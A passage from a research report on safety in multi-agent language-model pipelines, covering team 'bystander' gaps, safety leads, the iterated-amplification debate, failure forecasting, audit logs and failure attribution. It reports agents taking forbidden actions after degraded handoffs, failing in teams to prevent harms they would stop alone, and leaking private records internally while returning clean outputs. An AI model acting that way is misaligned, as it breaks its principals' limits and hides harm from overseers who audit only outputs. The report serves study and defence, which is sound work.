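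"Diffusion of responsibility" may also be the wrong name. Darley and Latané's students held back from going for help because others were there. A coder told to write one-eighth of a program may leave the rest alone simply because of that instruction. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that this is often sensible, since an agent that changes things outside its task can also cause harm. They measure whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team, which doesn't show whether the agents held back because of their teammates or because of their instructions.

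### Why reviewers did not fix it

Srinivasan and colleagues tried three ways of reviewing the team's work, and none reliably brought the team up to the level of a single agent. They gave every coder its own reviewer, had coders review one another, and had the manager review everything. The results were no more reliable when they added instructions to test the safety of the whole system and reject anything that made it worse.

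Human organisations have the same problem. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 because rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, failed in the cold. A presidential commission concluded that managers at the US space agency NASA had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) looks back on a study of NASA's records, which found instead that the managers had followed the rules. Flight after flight, engineers found damage to the seals, analysed it and classified it as an acceptable risk, and each safe landing made the next decision easier. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

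NASA had a four-level review that was supposed to catch such mistakes. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a whole day over thick packets of charts. Vaughan found that by the top level, this had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. The senior reviewers approved what they saw. Everybody knew about the damaged seals, but the material that reached the top no longer suggested that the damage was dangerous.

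Reviewers in an AI team face a similar problem when they see only one module of the program. In Shen and colleagues' software teams, reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own. The researchers suspect that having a reviewer can even make things worse, because the author checks less carefully when someone else will look. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

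### A safety lead and a safety document

Other changes to the team worked better. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat in which all nine agents could post. They also had the manager appoint one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program's safety and allowed to change any file. In another version, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and every coder received it. The table shows how much each change raised the team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

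| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable. With it, the team scored higher than an ordinary single agent on the sepsis task and closed about two-thirds of the gap on the news recommender. These are averages, though, and the effects varied a lot by model and task. The group chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but slightly lowered that of Opus 4.6. The safety lead on its own was the best single change for sepsis but did almost nothing for the news recommender.

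The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Agents with a lead tested and fixed the sepsis program more often, which accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. The document barely changed how often they tested, so Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

The lead's power to edit files may matter as much as its title. In another version, every coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was supposed to fix any problem it saw. In a third, coders had to report their concerns to the manager. Neither reliably closed the gap. Making everyone responsible puts the coders in much the same situation as the students on the intercom, and reporting to the manager adds another handoff. A reviewer, too, can only ask for changes, while the lead can make them. Nobody has tested a lead that can't edit files, so it isn't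 clear which part of the role makes the difference.

None of these changes made the programs better at both goals. The two goals conflict, so a safer program usually costs more or attracts fewer views. A team that discharged nobody would get a perfect safety score on the sepsis task but spend four times the budget. The safety lead and the document mainly shift the team towards the choice a single agent would make. That is useful only if the single agent's choice is a good one, which is covered in the later discussion of what alignment means for a whole pipeline.

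Srinivasan and colleagues also repeated the consultancy tasks with an ethics lead from outside the chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the lead alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a document raised it further.

### Which models show the gap?

The evidence comes mostly from Claude models, and the gap between a single agent and a team varies by model and task. Shen and colleagues found large gaps with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, the gap fell from about 48 points out of 100 to 5 on the consultancy tasks and from 15 to 1 on the sepsis task. On the news recommender, the single agent and the team improved by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap stayed at 14 points.

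This progress did not last in Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, where Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had gaps of about 35 points on the same sepsis data. The two studies built their teams differently, which may explain part of the change. Opus 4.1, which both tested, had a gap of 15 points on the sepsis task in one study and 5 in the other. On the consultancy tasks, the later models mostly had small gaps, except that teams of Opus 4.7 scored 0.8 to 0.95 points lower out of 7 when their prompts put business first.

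Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap in the two OpenAI models they tested, but neither is a convincing example of a safe team. GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics both alone and in a team, so there was little room for the team to do worse. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its teams could barely work together. Because OpenAI did not train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues scored them again using OpenAI's published rules. On that measure, the single agent and the team differed in only some of the scenarios, including the bank's.

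In a different test, the model families came out in the opposite order. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that other AI systems had already agreed on an answer, which was wrong. With two such systems, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 100 to 43 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also sometimes adopted the wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Despite the paper's title, this is closer to peer pressure than to diffusion of responsibility, because the model was alone and had a wrong answer to copy. Still, it is a reason not to conclude from Shen and colleagues' results that GPT models are safer in groups.

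Newer models from several developers also leave things undone in groups. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user their own agent and had the agents share a scarce resource. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Between the smallest and largest groups, the proportion of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 per cent.

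In another test, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and each caller had a separate agent. Some patients' details arrived over several calls. Having the information wasn't enough, as with the blockers that agents could read and still disregard. Of the patients the Opus 5 agents failed to book in time, 57 per cent had an agent that knew all the relevant facts when it last acted.

These agents worked for different people and had no common goal, so the setting is not a pipeline. Paliskara and colleagues also measured how well the group did, not how ethically it behaved. Still, their results help show when a lead is useful. Adding a lead to the groups with the shared budget improved results at every size, apparently because one agent now decided which jobs mattered most. But when personal assistants placed a group order, letting only a lead complete it helped about as much as trying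 again. The usual problem was that an agent placed the order before reading a message with someone's request, and a lead can't act on a request it hasn't seen. Making agents read their messages first worked much better.

The main limitation of all these results is the choice of tasks. Shen and colleagues chose cases where real companies had made money by doing harm, and in both programming tasks the goals conflict by design. These tasks are good for revealing a difference between teams and single agents, but they don't show how often it would appear in ordinary work, where the goals are usually compatible. In the network example, the user can have both the security team's approval and the Friday deadline if one of the agents asks for the approval early enough.

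## Can tests of each agent predict what the whole pipeline will do?

Testing one agent on sample handoffs is faster and cheaper than running the whole pipeline. But separate tests aren't enough, because well-behaved agents don't always make a well-behaved pipeline, as the teams of coders and consultants show. There is still a serious argument that aligned agents can make an aligned pipeline under the right conditions, and those conditions help explain where real pipelines go wrong.

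### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) summarises a proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, for training AI systems that can do more than the people supervising them. The process starts with a weak assistant that is aligned with some person. In the amplification step, the person splits a harder task into parts and gives them to many copies of the assistant. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to do quickly what the person and the copies did slowly together. The new assistant then replaces the old one, and the two steps repeat.

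The argument that iterated amplification and distillation is safe works by induction. The first assistant, A₀, is aligned. If the assistant after n rounds, Aₙ, is aligned, then a person working with copies of it forms an aligned group, and an assistant trained to match that group is aligned too. Every later assistant is therefore aligned, however capable it becomes. A pipeline has no distillation step, but amplification looks a lot like a coordinator with subagents, so the same reasoning would cover many pipelines.

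The conclusion holds only if the first assistant is aligned and both steps preserve alignment. Christiano's standard for alignment is behaving well on every input, not just most. Cotra adds that any untrained parts, such as search or logic, must also preserve alignment. In a pipeline, those parts include the software that routes messages and decides when to compact an agent's history.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, criticized the amplification step in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces sensible replies in Chinese. Searle argued that since the person doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system doesn't either. Yudkowsky disagrees, because a whole can have a property that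 its parts lack. By the same reasoning, a system made of aligned parts can fail to be aligned. For example, the person following the rules may have excellent taste in food, but can't use it when the symbols are a restaurant order, because they can't read them.

Yudkowsky thinks an agent's alignment covers only what the agent understands. Christiano had described a system of people who each work for one day and pass questions to one another, where nobody sees the overall picture. If none of them understands what the system is doing, none can object to it. The coder who ranked news articles by how likely they were to be false may have been in this position.

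Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever scores well on some measure. The plan was to start with agents that contain no harmful pressure of this kind and combine them without adding any. The argument was never that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned", and Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation between them. For example, one group of agents might decide to raise a video site's revenue by raising its views, and a second group, told only about the views, might count each one three times.

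Both sides therefore accept that aligned parts are not enough. They disagree about whether people can split hard thinking into small pieces without creating harmful optimisation, and Christiano proposed settling this by experiment. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran relay programming experiments with people in place of AI systems. Each programmer worked on a problem for about ten minutes, then left notes for the next to continue from. The programmers all wanted to solve the problem, so the relays tested how well work survives being split up but provided little evidence about whether good intentions do. OpenAI's first amplification experiments also left that question open, because they replaced the human's judgement with an algorithm for simplicity.

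*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept, because whether an agent is aligned depends on its circumstances. An agent may behave well only because it has little power, or because nothing has prompted it to consider the harmful option. Its good behaviour on small tasks is then weak evidence of what it will do with larger ones. In a pipeline, an agent's circumstances include the handoff it receives, so a tester who writes clear handoffs tests the agent in unusually good circumstances.

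### A perfect score and a bad pipeline

Suppose an executor never takes a forbidden action when its handoff is clear, but takes one 85 per cent of the time when the handoff is degraded, about the rate that Sun and colleagues found for mostly damaged handoffs. If d is the share of handoffs that arrive degraded, then

pipeline error rate = (1 − d) × 0 + d × 0.85.

The pipeline takes the forbidden action about 4 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of handoffs are degraded, and about 43 per cent of the time when half are. A component test that uses clear handoffs gives an error rate of 0 per cent in both cases. The executor is the same in both pipelines, so the whole difference comes from what the other agents write.

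A more careful builder would also test the executor on degraded handoffs and measure how often the earlier agents produce them. Multiplying the executor's failure rate on those handoffs by their frequency gives a better forecast, but only if the test handoffs have the same kind of damage as the real ones. Sun and colleagues' results illustrate how much the kind of damage can matter. Multihop compression deactivated 97.2 per cent of blockers and led to forbidden actions in 31.9 per cent of episodes. If those actions all followed a deactivated blocker, the executors took forbidden actions on about 33 per cent of the damaged handoffs. A builder who applied that rate to ownership deferral, which deactivated 76.7 per cent of blockers, would forecast forbidden actions in about 25 per cent of episodes, but the actual figure was 60.8 per cent.

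Component tests can also make a pipeline look worse than it is. An agent that makes many mistakes does less harm if the next one corrects them, as some of the agents did in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains. Engineers faced the general problem of predicting a system's behavior from its parts long before language models existed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites earlier work showing that accidents can arise from how controllers interact even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking components can't replace checking the system.

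### Why the same pipeline behaves differently

Even a builder who tests the whole pipeline may see different behaviour later, because language models work partly by chance. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the network example, the planner might write "only after security approves" in one run and "the process includes a security review" in another. Repeated tests of the planner would show how often it writes each version, but in a pipeline each agent's variations combine with the others'. If each of four agents has three importantly different ways of writing its message, there are 81 combinations. Ten tests of each agent would probably turn up most of the wordings, but ten runs of the pipeline can cover at most ten of the combinations.

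The order of events also matters when agents work in parallel or wait for people. The sender might open its message just before or just after the security team replies. The agents that placed group orders too early in Paliskara and colleagues' tests had a similar problem. A test that delivers every message in a fixed order won't reveal this kind of failure.

Real use also produces inputs that no tester wrote. Testers can invent contracts, emails and difficult customers, but the later agents in a pipeline mostly read text written by other agents, and that text depends on everything that came before it. Summer Yue's explanation of the inbox failure suggests that the length of an input alone can cause problems that tests missed.

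Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a forecast that multiplies their error rates is unreliable. Suppose a writer makes an error in 10 per cent of documents, and a reviewer misses 10 per cent of the errors in a separate test. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the writer's errors, 1 per cent of documents leave the pipeline with an error. If both agents run on the same model and the reviewer misses the very kinds of error the writer makes, the figure is 10 per cent.

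Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, studied this effect in groups of agents that vote or debate. Using the small models Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. They explain this by counting "effective channels", or independent sources of evidence, so that two agents who reason almost identically count as one channel. In their model, K channels leave at most

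(1 − α)^K

of the original uncertainty about the answer, where α measures how much each new channel adds. If α is 0.5, one channel leaves up to half the uncertainty and four leave about 6 per cent. Adding copies of an agent raises the number of agents but may hardly raise K. A vote is not a pipeline, but a builder who adds a second reviewer on the same model faces the same problem.

Finally, if a builder upgrades only the agent that writes summaries, the executor's old test results may no longer apply, even though the executor hasn't changed. In Chen's experiments, an agent that usually followed a rule when it acted on its own summaries often broke it when it acted on another model's. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that different models fail in characteristically different ways, so a new model can bring failures that the old tests didn't cover. It also found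 that failed runs often finished without any error message, so software that checks only for crashes would have counted them as successes.

### Predicting success from the architecture

If testing each agent falls short, a builder might instead predict a pipeline's behaviour from its architecture, meaning which agents can message which. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt. The revised 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each pairing a model with an architecture on one of six sets of tasks: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, fixing software and using a command line. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now well behind the best models. Single agents and teams had matched computing budgets.

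Matching the budgets matters because a team usually gets more attempts at a problem than a single agent does. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. Teams beat a single agent's one attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they had no advantage once the single agent could also make several attempts.

Kim and colleagues found that the effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. A coordinator with subagents raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent on financial analysis, where different agents can look into revenue, costs and regulation at the same time. Independent agents lowered the rate from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent on Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before. The table shows the averages over all six sets of tasks.

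| Architecture | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, results joined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator with subagents | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with some messages between subagents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The paper's best-known finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. This cannot mean that a team fails 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent already failed at about 53 per cent of tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If each of n agents fails with probability p, and any one failure spoils the result, the team fails with probability at most n × p, which is n times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' main teams had no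 more than four agents.

The 17.2 measures the extra work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text the agents produced. When they counted failed tasks instead, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The larger figures don't track success very well, since the debating agents had nearly twice the coordinator's amplification but completed slightly more tasks.

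Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to predict how many tasks a configuration would complete. They tested it on configurations left out of the fitting, using R², the share of the variation in results that the equation accounts for. The full equation, with 20 parameters, had an R² of 0.373, compared with 0.360 for a version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. The measures of coordination, including error amplification, therefore added almost nothing. One likely reason is that each architecture had a single fixed value for each measure, whatever the task, so the equation had no information about how well the agents in a particular configuration worked together.

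The equation was better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores. It picked the best architecture for 87 per cent of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20 per cent for random choice and 54 per cent for a rule based only on the model's ability. But those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks as the ones used in the fitting, and the equation predicted success rates poorly when a whole set was left out.

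The most robust result was a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent completes about 45 per cent of the tasks. In software repair and command-line work, the rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set.

A formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability r and misleads a right one with probability s. If a share p of the agents start out right, the round lowers accuracy whenever

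p > r / (r + s).

If r is 0.3 and s is 0.1, for example, discussion hurts any group in which more than 75 per cent of the agents start out right. The formula assumes that r and s stay the same however many agents are right, which is doubtful. It is still useful here because r and s describe how agents respond to one another, and tests of a single agent working alone cannot measure them.

Kim and colleagues' work has two gaps for the pipelines in this report. They didn't test a plain line, in which each agent works from the previous agent's output. They also measured only whether the agents completed the task, so a team could have scored full marks even if it sent the vendor its summary before security had approved it. A builder can't assume that better task performance brings better safety. Stronger models completed more tasks in Kim and colleagues' tests, but the safety gap between teams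 and single agents showed no clear trend from model to model.

### Predicting failure from the number of handoffs

Another approach is to look for patterns in records of pipelines that failed. The standard collection comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They studied seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted 14 kinds of failure into three groups, in a list called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). System design issues include an agent disobeying the task specification or losing the conversation history. Inter-agent misalignment includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. Task verification failures are missing or inadequate checks of the result. People using the list mostly agreed on how to label a run, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then used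 the list to label 1,642 traces (records of runs).

In MAST, "misalignment" means that agents fail to work together, not that the pipeline breaks its principal's limits or harms anyone. MAST's list of failures also reflects the systems it came from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in each of those systems shared a coordinator and a workspace, and that some of the failures, such as a conversation resetting, don't arise when every agent keeps its own context.

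Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, used the MAST traces to test a simple forecast. If each handoff of instructions goes wrong with the same probability q, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of h handoffs goes wrong is

1 − (1 − q)^h.

Rong He counted a run as having gone wrong if it had any failure in the inter-agent group. MAST doesn't record the number of handoffs, so Rong He had to extract it from logs in several formats, and could do so for 1,012 traces from five frameworks. The count is easy to get wrong. An early version found only one handoff in a typical MetaGPT run instead of four, which would have implied that most handoffs in that framework fail.

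If the formula is right, failures should become more common as the number of handoffs rises, and overall they did. But nearly all the evidence came from one framework, Magentic. ChatDev showed a similar but uncertain trend, and the number of handoffs hardly varied in the other three frameworks. Rong He therefore gave each framework its own baseline failure rate, in addition to the failures from handoffs, and estimated q at 0.061, or about one handoff in sixteen.

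The next table shows how far that number goes without the baselines. The forecast applies the formula to each framework's median number of handoffs.

| Framework | Median handoffs | Forecast from q alone | Runs that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 14 | 59% | 62% |
| Magentic | 17 | 66% | 60% |
| AppWorld | 8 | 40% | 77% |
| MetaGPT | 4 | 22% | 63% |
| HyperAgent | 4 | 22% | 82% |

The forecast is close for ChatDev and Magentic, but q was estimated from those two frameworks. For the others it is far too low, and the baselines have to account for the rest. Someone with a new framework would not know its baseline without running it, so the formula can't yet replace a test of the whole pipeline. Rong He points out that q may also be too high, because a run that is already going wrong tends to loop and so produces more handoffs. Some of the extra handoffs would then be a result of failure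 rather than a cause.

Rong He also offers a theory of how many findings reach the top of a hierarchy. Suppose an agent that receives b findings keeps each with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is the chance of keeping a single finding and δ measures how quickly crowding makes things worse. If N findings pass up through k tiers of agents, and each agent receives b = N^(1/k) items, the expected number that survive is

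N × (C × b^(−δ))^k = C^k × N^(1−δ).

The part that depends on N is the same for any number of tiers, so giving each agent less to read does not reduce the total loss from crowding. Each added tier multiplies the result by C. Rong He estimated C at 0.571 from how often a research agent mentioned a lone search result in its next step. After also accounting for instructions that go wrong in handoffs, a pipeline with two tiers keeps only about 54 per cent of what one agent would. This estimate is probably too low, because the agent may have had no use for many of the results it left out, and a subagent's report is rather different from a search result.

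The top agent in a hierarchy reads fewer items and so has fewer chances to take in a false one, which is the advantage that "integrity" in the paper's title refers to. If 2 per cent of items are false, an agent that reads 100 findings directly has a 13 per cent chance of avoiding every false one, while an agent that reads ten summaries has an 82 per cent chance. But this calculation assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding. Rong He reasons that an error in a subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes. Many of the false figures that Singh and Pawar studied did not disappear, because the agents had already passed them on.

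Other researchers have tried to forecast how a failure spreads or what kind it will be. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) plants one error in a network of agents and models its spread much like that of a disease. An agent is more likely to accept the error when more of its neighbours already do, so errors can spread rapidly in densely connected teams, while in a line they advance one agent at a time. Because the model starts with an error already in place, it doesn't predict how often errors arise.

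*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares ways of organising agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper suggests that a builder could predict which failures on the MAST list a design is prone to from its specification alone. The evidence so far is a few cases that were matched to the list afterwards, and one of them didn't fit any single kind of failure.

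### How much testing the whole pipeline needs

None of these forecasts covers safety. Kim and colleagues predict completed tasks, and Rong He predicts lost findings and misdirected work. A builder still has to run a particular pipeline from end to end and count the violations to learn how often it will break a particular rule.

A handful of test runs can easily miss violations. The pipeline with 5 per cent degraded handoffs breaks its rule in about 4 per cent of runs, so it has roughly a 42 per cent chance of getting through 20 test runs without a violation. As a rule of thumb, if n independent runs show no violations, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be nearly 3 per cent, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. The runs also have to resemble real use, including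 long documents, late replies and handoffs that the agents wrote themselves. If the builder replaces one of the models, the count has to start again because the earlier runs tested a different pipeline.

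## Can an outsider find out what happened and who is responsible?

Suppose the sender in the network example emails the summary, and the next day the security team finds a detail in it that should not have left the company. The company asks an auditor who had no part in building the pipeline to find out what the agents did, which step led to the email, and whether anybody had authorised it. The auditor can confirm from the mail server's log that the summary went out, but can't tell from it why the sender sent it. Even after learning why, the auditor would still have to find out whether the sender had permission.

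| Question | Records needed | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Every message, tool call and file change, in order | The messages between agents |
| Which step caused the outcome? | What each agent received as well as what it wrote, and a way to run the pipeline again | The inputs, and the exact models and settings |
| Was the action authorised? | The principal's original instructions, the permissions passed on at each handoff, and any approvals | Anything that connects the action to a permission |

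*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, also distinguishes the agent that caused an outcome from the person who authorised it. Li and colleagues want to prevent accountability drift, where a log shows an action but not that anyone allowed it. They want the software to record the rules in force, the agent's authority and the supporting evidence when it allows an action. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for this record, as Summer Yue's exchange with OpenClaw showed.

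Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that a debugging log also can't prove which agent made an entry, that the entries are in the right order, or that the log is complete. A builder fixing a bug can usually work without that proof, but it matters much more once several parties have a reason to blame one another. Some of the remedies discussed later use tamper-evident records for this reason.

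### A clean answer can hide a leak

The AgentLeak runs that Li and colleagues replayed come from a test in *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026). The paper reports that, in real healthcare workflows, a scheduling agent sent another agent a patient's complete medical record and then returned a harmless appointment confirmation. Anyone who checked only the confirmation would have approved it.

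The test has 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and company administration. Each task comes with a set of private details, typically 29, of which the agents need about three. One agent did each task alone, and then a coordinator and a worker did it together. The five models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. A leak here means that an agent shared a private detail the task didn't require, even if nobody outside the system saw it.

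In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7 per cent), the pair of agents leaked something internally but produced a clean final output. The paper describes this as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Such an audit would miss about 60 per cent of the runs that leaked anywhere. The gap between output leaks and internal leaks was widest for GPT-4o, which leaked in 17.2 per cent of final outputs and 76.8 per cent of messages between agents.

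An audit of final outputs alone would also rank the two designs in the wrong order. The single agent leaked in 43.2 per cent of its final outputs and the pair in 27.2 per cent, so the pair looks more private. But the pair leaked in 68.9 per cent of runs when internal messages and shared memory were included. The attacks in half of the tasks don't explain this result, since messages leaked about as often in the other half. Most of the leaks were paraphrases identified by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which in a separate check missed about 7 per cent of leaks and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of clean passages.

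Clean outputs are also poor evidence that agents passed on a rule, because an executor can take the safe action even after a handoff has dropped the rule. An auditor therefore needs the internal messages, but a complete log of them is one more place from which private details can leak. In a smaller sample, more than 60 per cent of system logs contained such details for every model. When El Yagoubi and colleagues masked the details before agents passed them on, internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent of runs, but task success also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. Masking would also leave gaps in the auditor's record wherever a masked detail affected what happened next.

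### Naming the agent and the step

In failure attribution, a judge, usually a language model, reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. The standard test is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best score was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, and that some methods did worse than guessing. The judges included reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

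The test needs a definition of the step to be found. Let τ be a failed run, and let R(τ, t) be the run that results when somebody corrects step t and lets the agents carry on from there. The decisive error is

t* = the smallest t for which R(τ, t) succeeds,

or in words, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

In *AgenTracer*, a different group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), used this definition to label failures automatically. DeepSeek-R1, which is given the right answer, proposes a small correction to each step in turn. The agents run again from that step, and the search stops at the first correction that makes the run succeed. The group also planted errors in successful runs. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which the group used to train a small model, Qwen3-8B.

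The trained model named the correct agent in about 64 per cent of Who&When cases without being told the right answer to the task, compared with about 50 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. It did about as well as Claude at finding the step where the error occurred, with 21 per cent against 19 in hand-built systems and 37 per cent against 39 in automatically generated ones. One example shows why steps are hard to find. A pipeline had to name the region where a company sold the most infant formula, and gave the wrong one. An agent had opened a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake only became apparent at step 11. The untrained Qwen3-8B blamed a coding error at step 6.

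Labels made this way can be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was told not to reveal the whole solution, but a useful hint at an early, harmless step might still rescue the run, and the procedure would then label that step as the cause of the failure. A rerun can also succeed by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for this by repeating a step many times and comparing how often the run fails. An outsider may not be able to do this. Du and Chen note that an exact rerun needs the same model weights, the same settings and a server doing nothing else at the time. If the developer hosts the model online, the auditor can only estimate.

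In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21 per cent of Who&When's failures, because the logs contain only what the agents wrote and not what they received. In the network example, such a log would begin with the reviewer's message, so it would show that the user "would like" a summary sent after security approval, but not that the user had said "nothing goes out". To test how much the records matter, Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures with complete logs from three systems, one of them a single agent with several modules, and then removed parts of the logs.

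| What the judge could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, the task and the system's design | 56% | 19% |
| The full log, including inputs | 66% | 30% |
| The full log and a way to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were among the better judges, but the inputs made the largest difference. In all four rows, the judge also knew the right answer to the task. When the judge didn't have that answer, accuracy with the full log fell to 59 and 26 per cent. An auditor is closer to this situation, having to work out what the pipeline should have done.

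Newer models have not solved the problem. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judged logs one step at a time and found the right step in 16 to 32 per cent of cases, depending on the set of failures. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B did about as well. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that accuracy didn't rise consistently with model size. Specialised methods help somewhat. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher step accuracy on Who&When than the methods it was compared with, but steps remained much harder to find than agents.

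According to *SAFARI*, some logs no longer fit in even the largest context windows, so it gives the judge tools to search and read them in parts. The judge then has to decide what to look at and what to remember, much as the agents did.

High scores on these tests also need checking. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then planting an error. The right answer is therefore certain, but a planted error may look odd even to a judge that has read only that message. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found this problem in another test, AFTraj, which mixes planted and natural errors. A simple classifier that read one message at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. That classifier would be of little use in the network example, where every message looks reasonable by itself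 and the fault appears only when someone compares them.

### When no single step is the cause

In the network example, the reviewer restated the user's ban as a preference. The planner reduced it to a process that "includes a security review", the writer passed this on, and the sender didn't ask whether security had approved. If correcting any one of these steps would have stopped the email, all four count as decisive errors. Researchers who follow the rule of choosing the earliest error would blame the reviewer, even though its message still included "after security approval". The rule gives them one answer to score against, but it doesn't show that the reviewer did more harm than the planner.

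Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was responsible for catching a mistake and missed it, because until then the run could still have recovered. The two rules can give different answers for the false cost figure for Boeing that passed through Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline. The researcher agent that produced the figure is at fault under Who&When's rule, but under Chen and colleagues' rule the reviewer is, if checking figures was part of its job. The reviewer had no access to the filings, though, so a builder would achieve little by rewriting its prompt.

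Experts also disagree about which agent and which step were responsible for a failure. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several equally valid explanations, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. Some of the judges' low scores may therefore be due to questions that have no single right answer.

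The opposite problem arises when two causes are each enough. If two agents had both told the sender to go ahead, and either message would have persuaded it, then correcting one changes nothing and the test finds no decisive error at all. *DCFA* (2026) gets round this by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, even if it doesn't prevent it. Du and Chen instead give every cause a degree of responsibility, following earlier work by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern:

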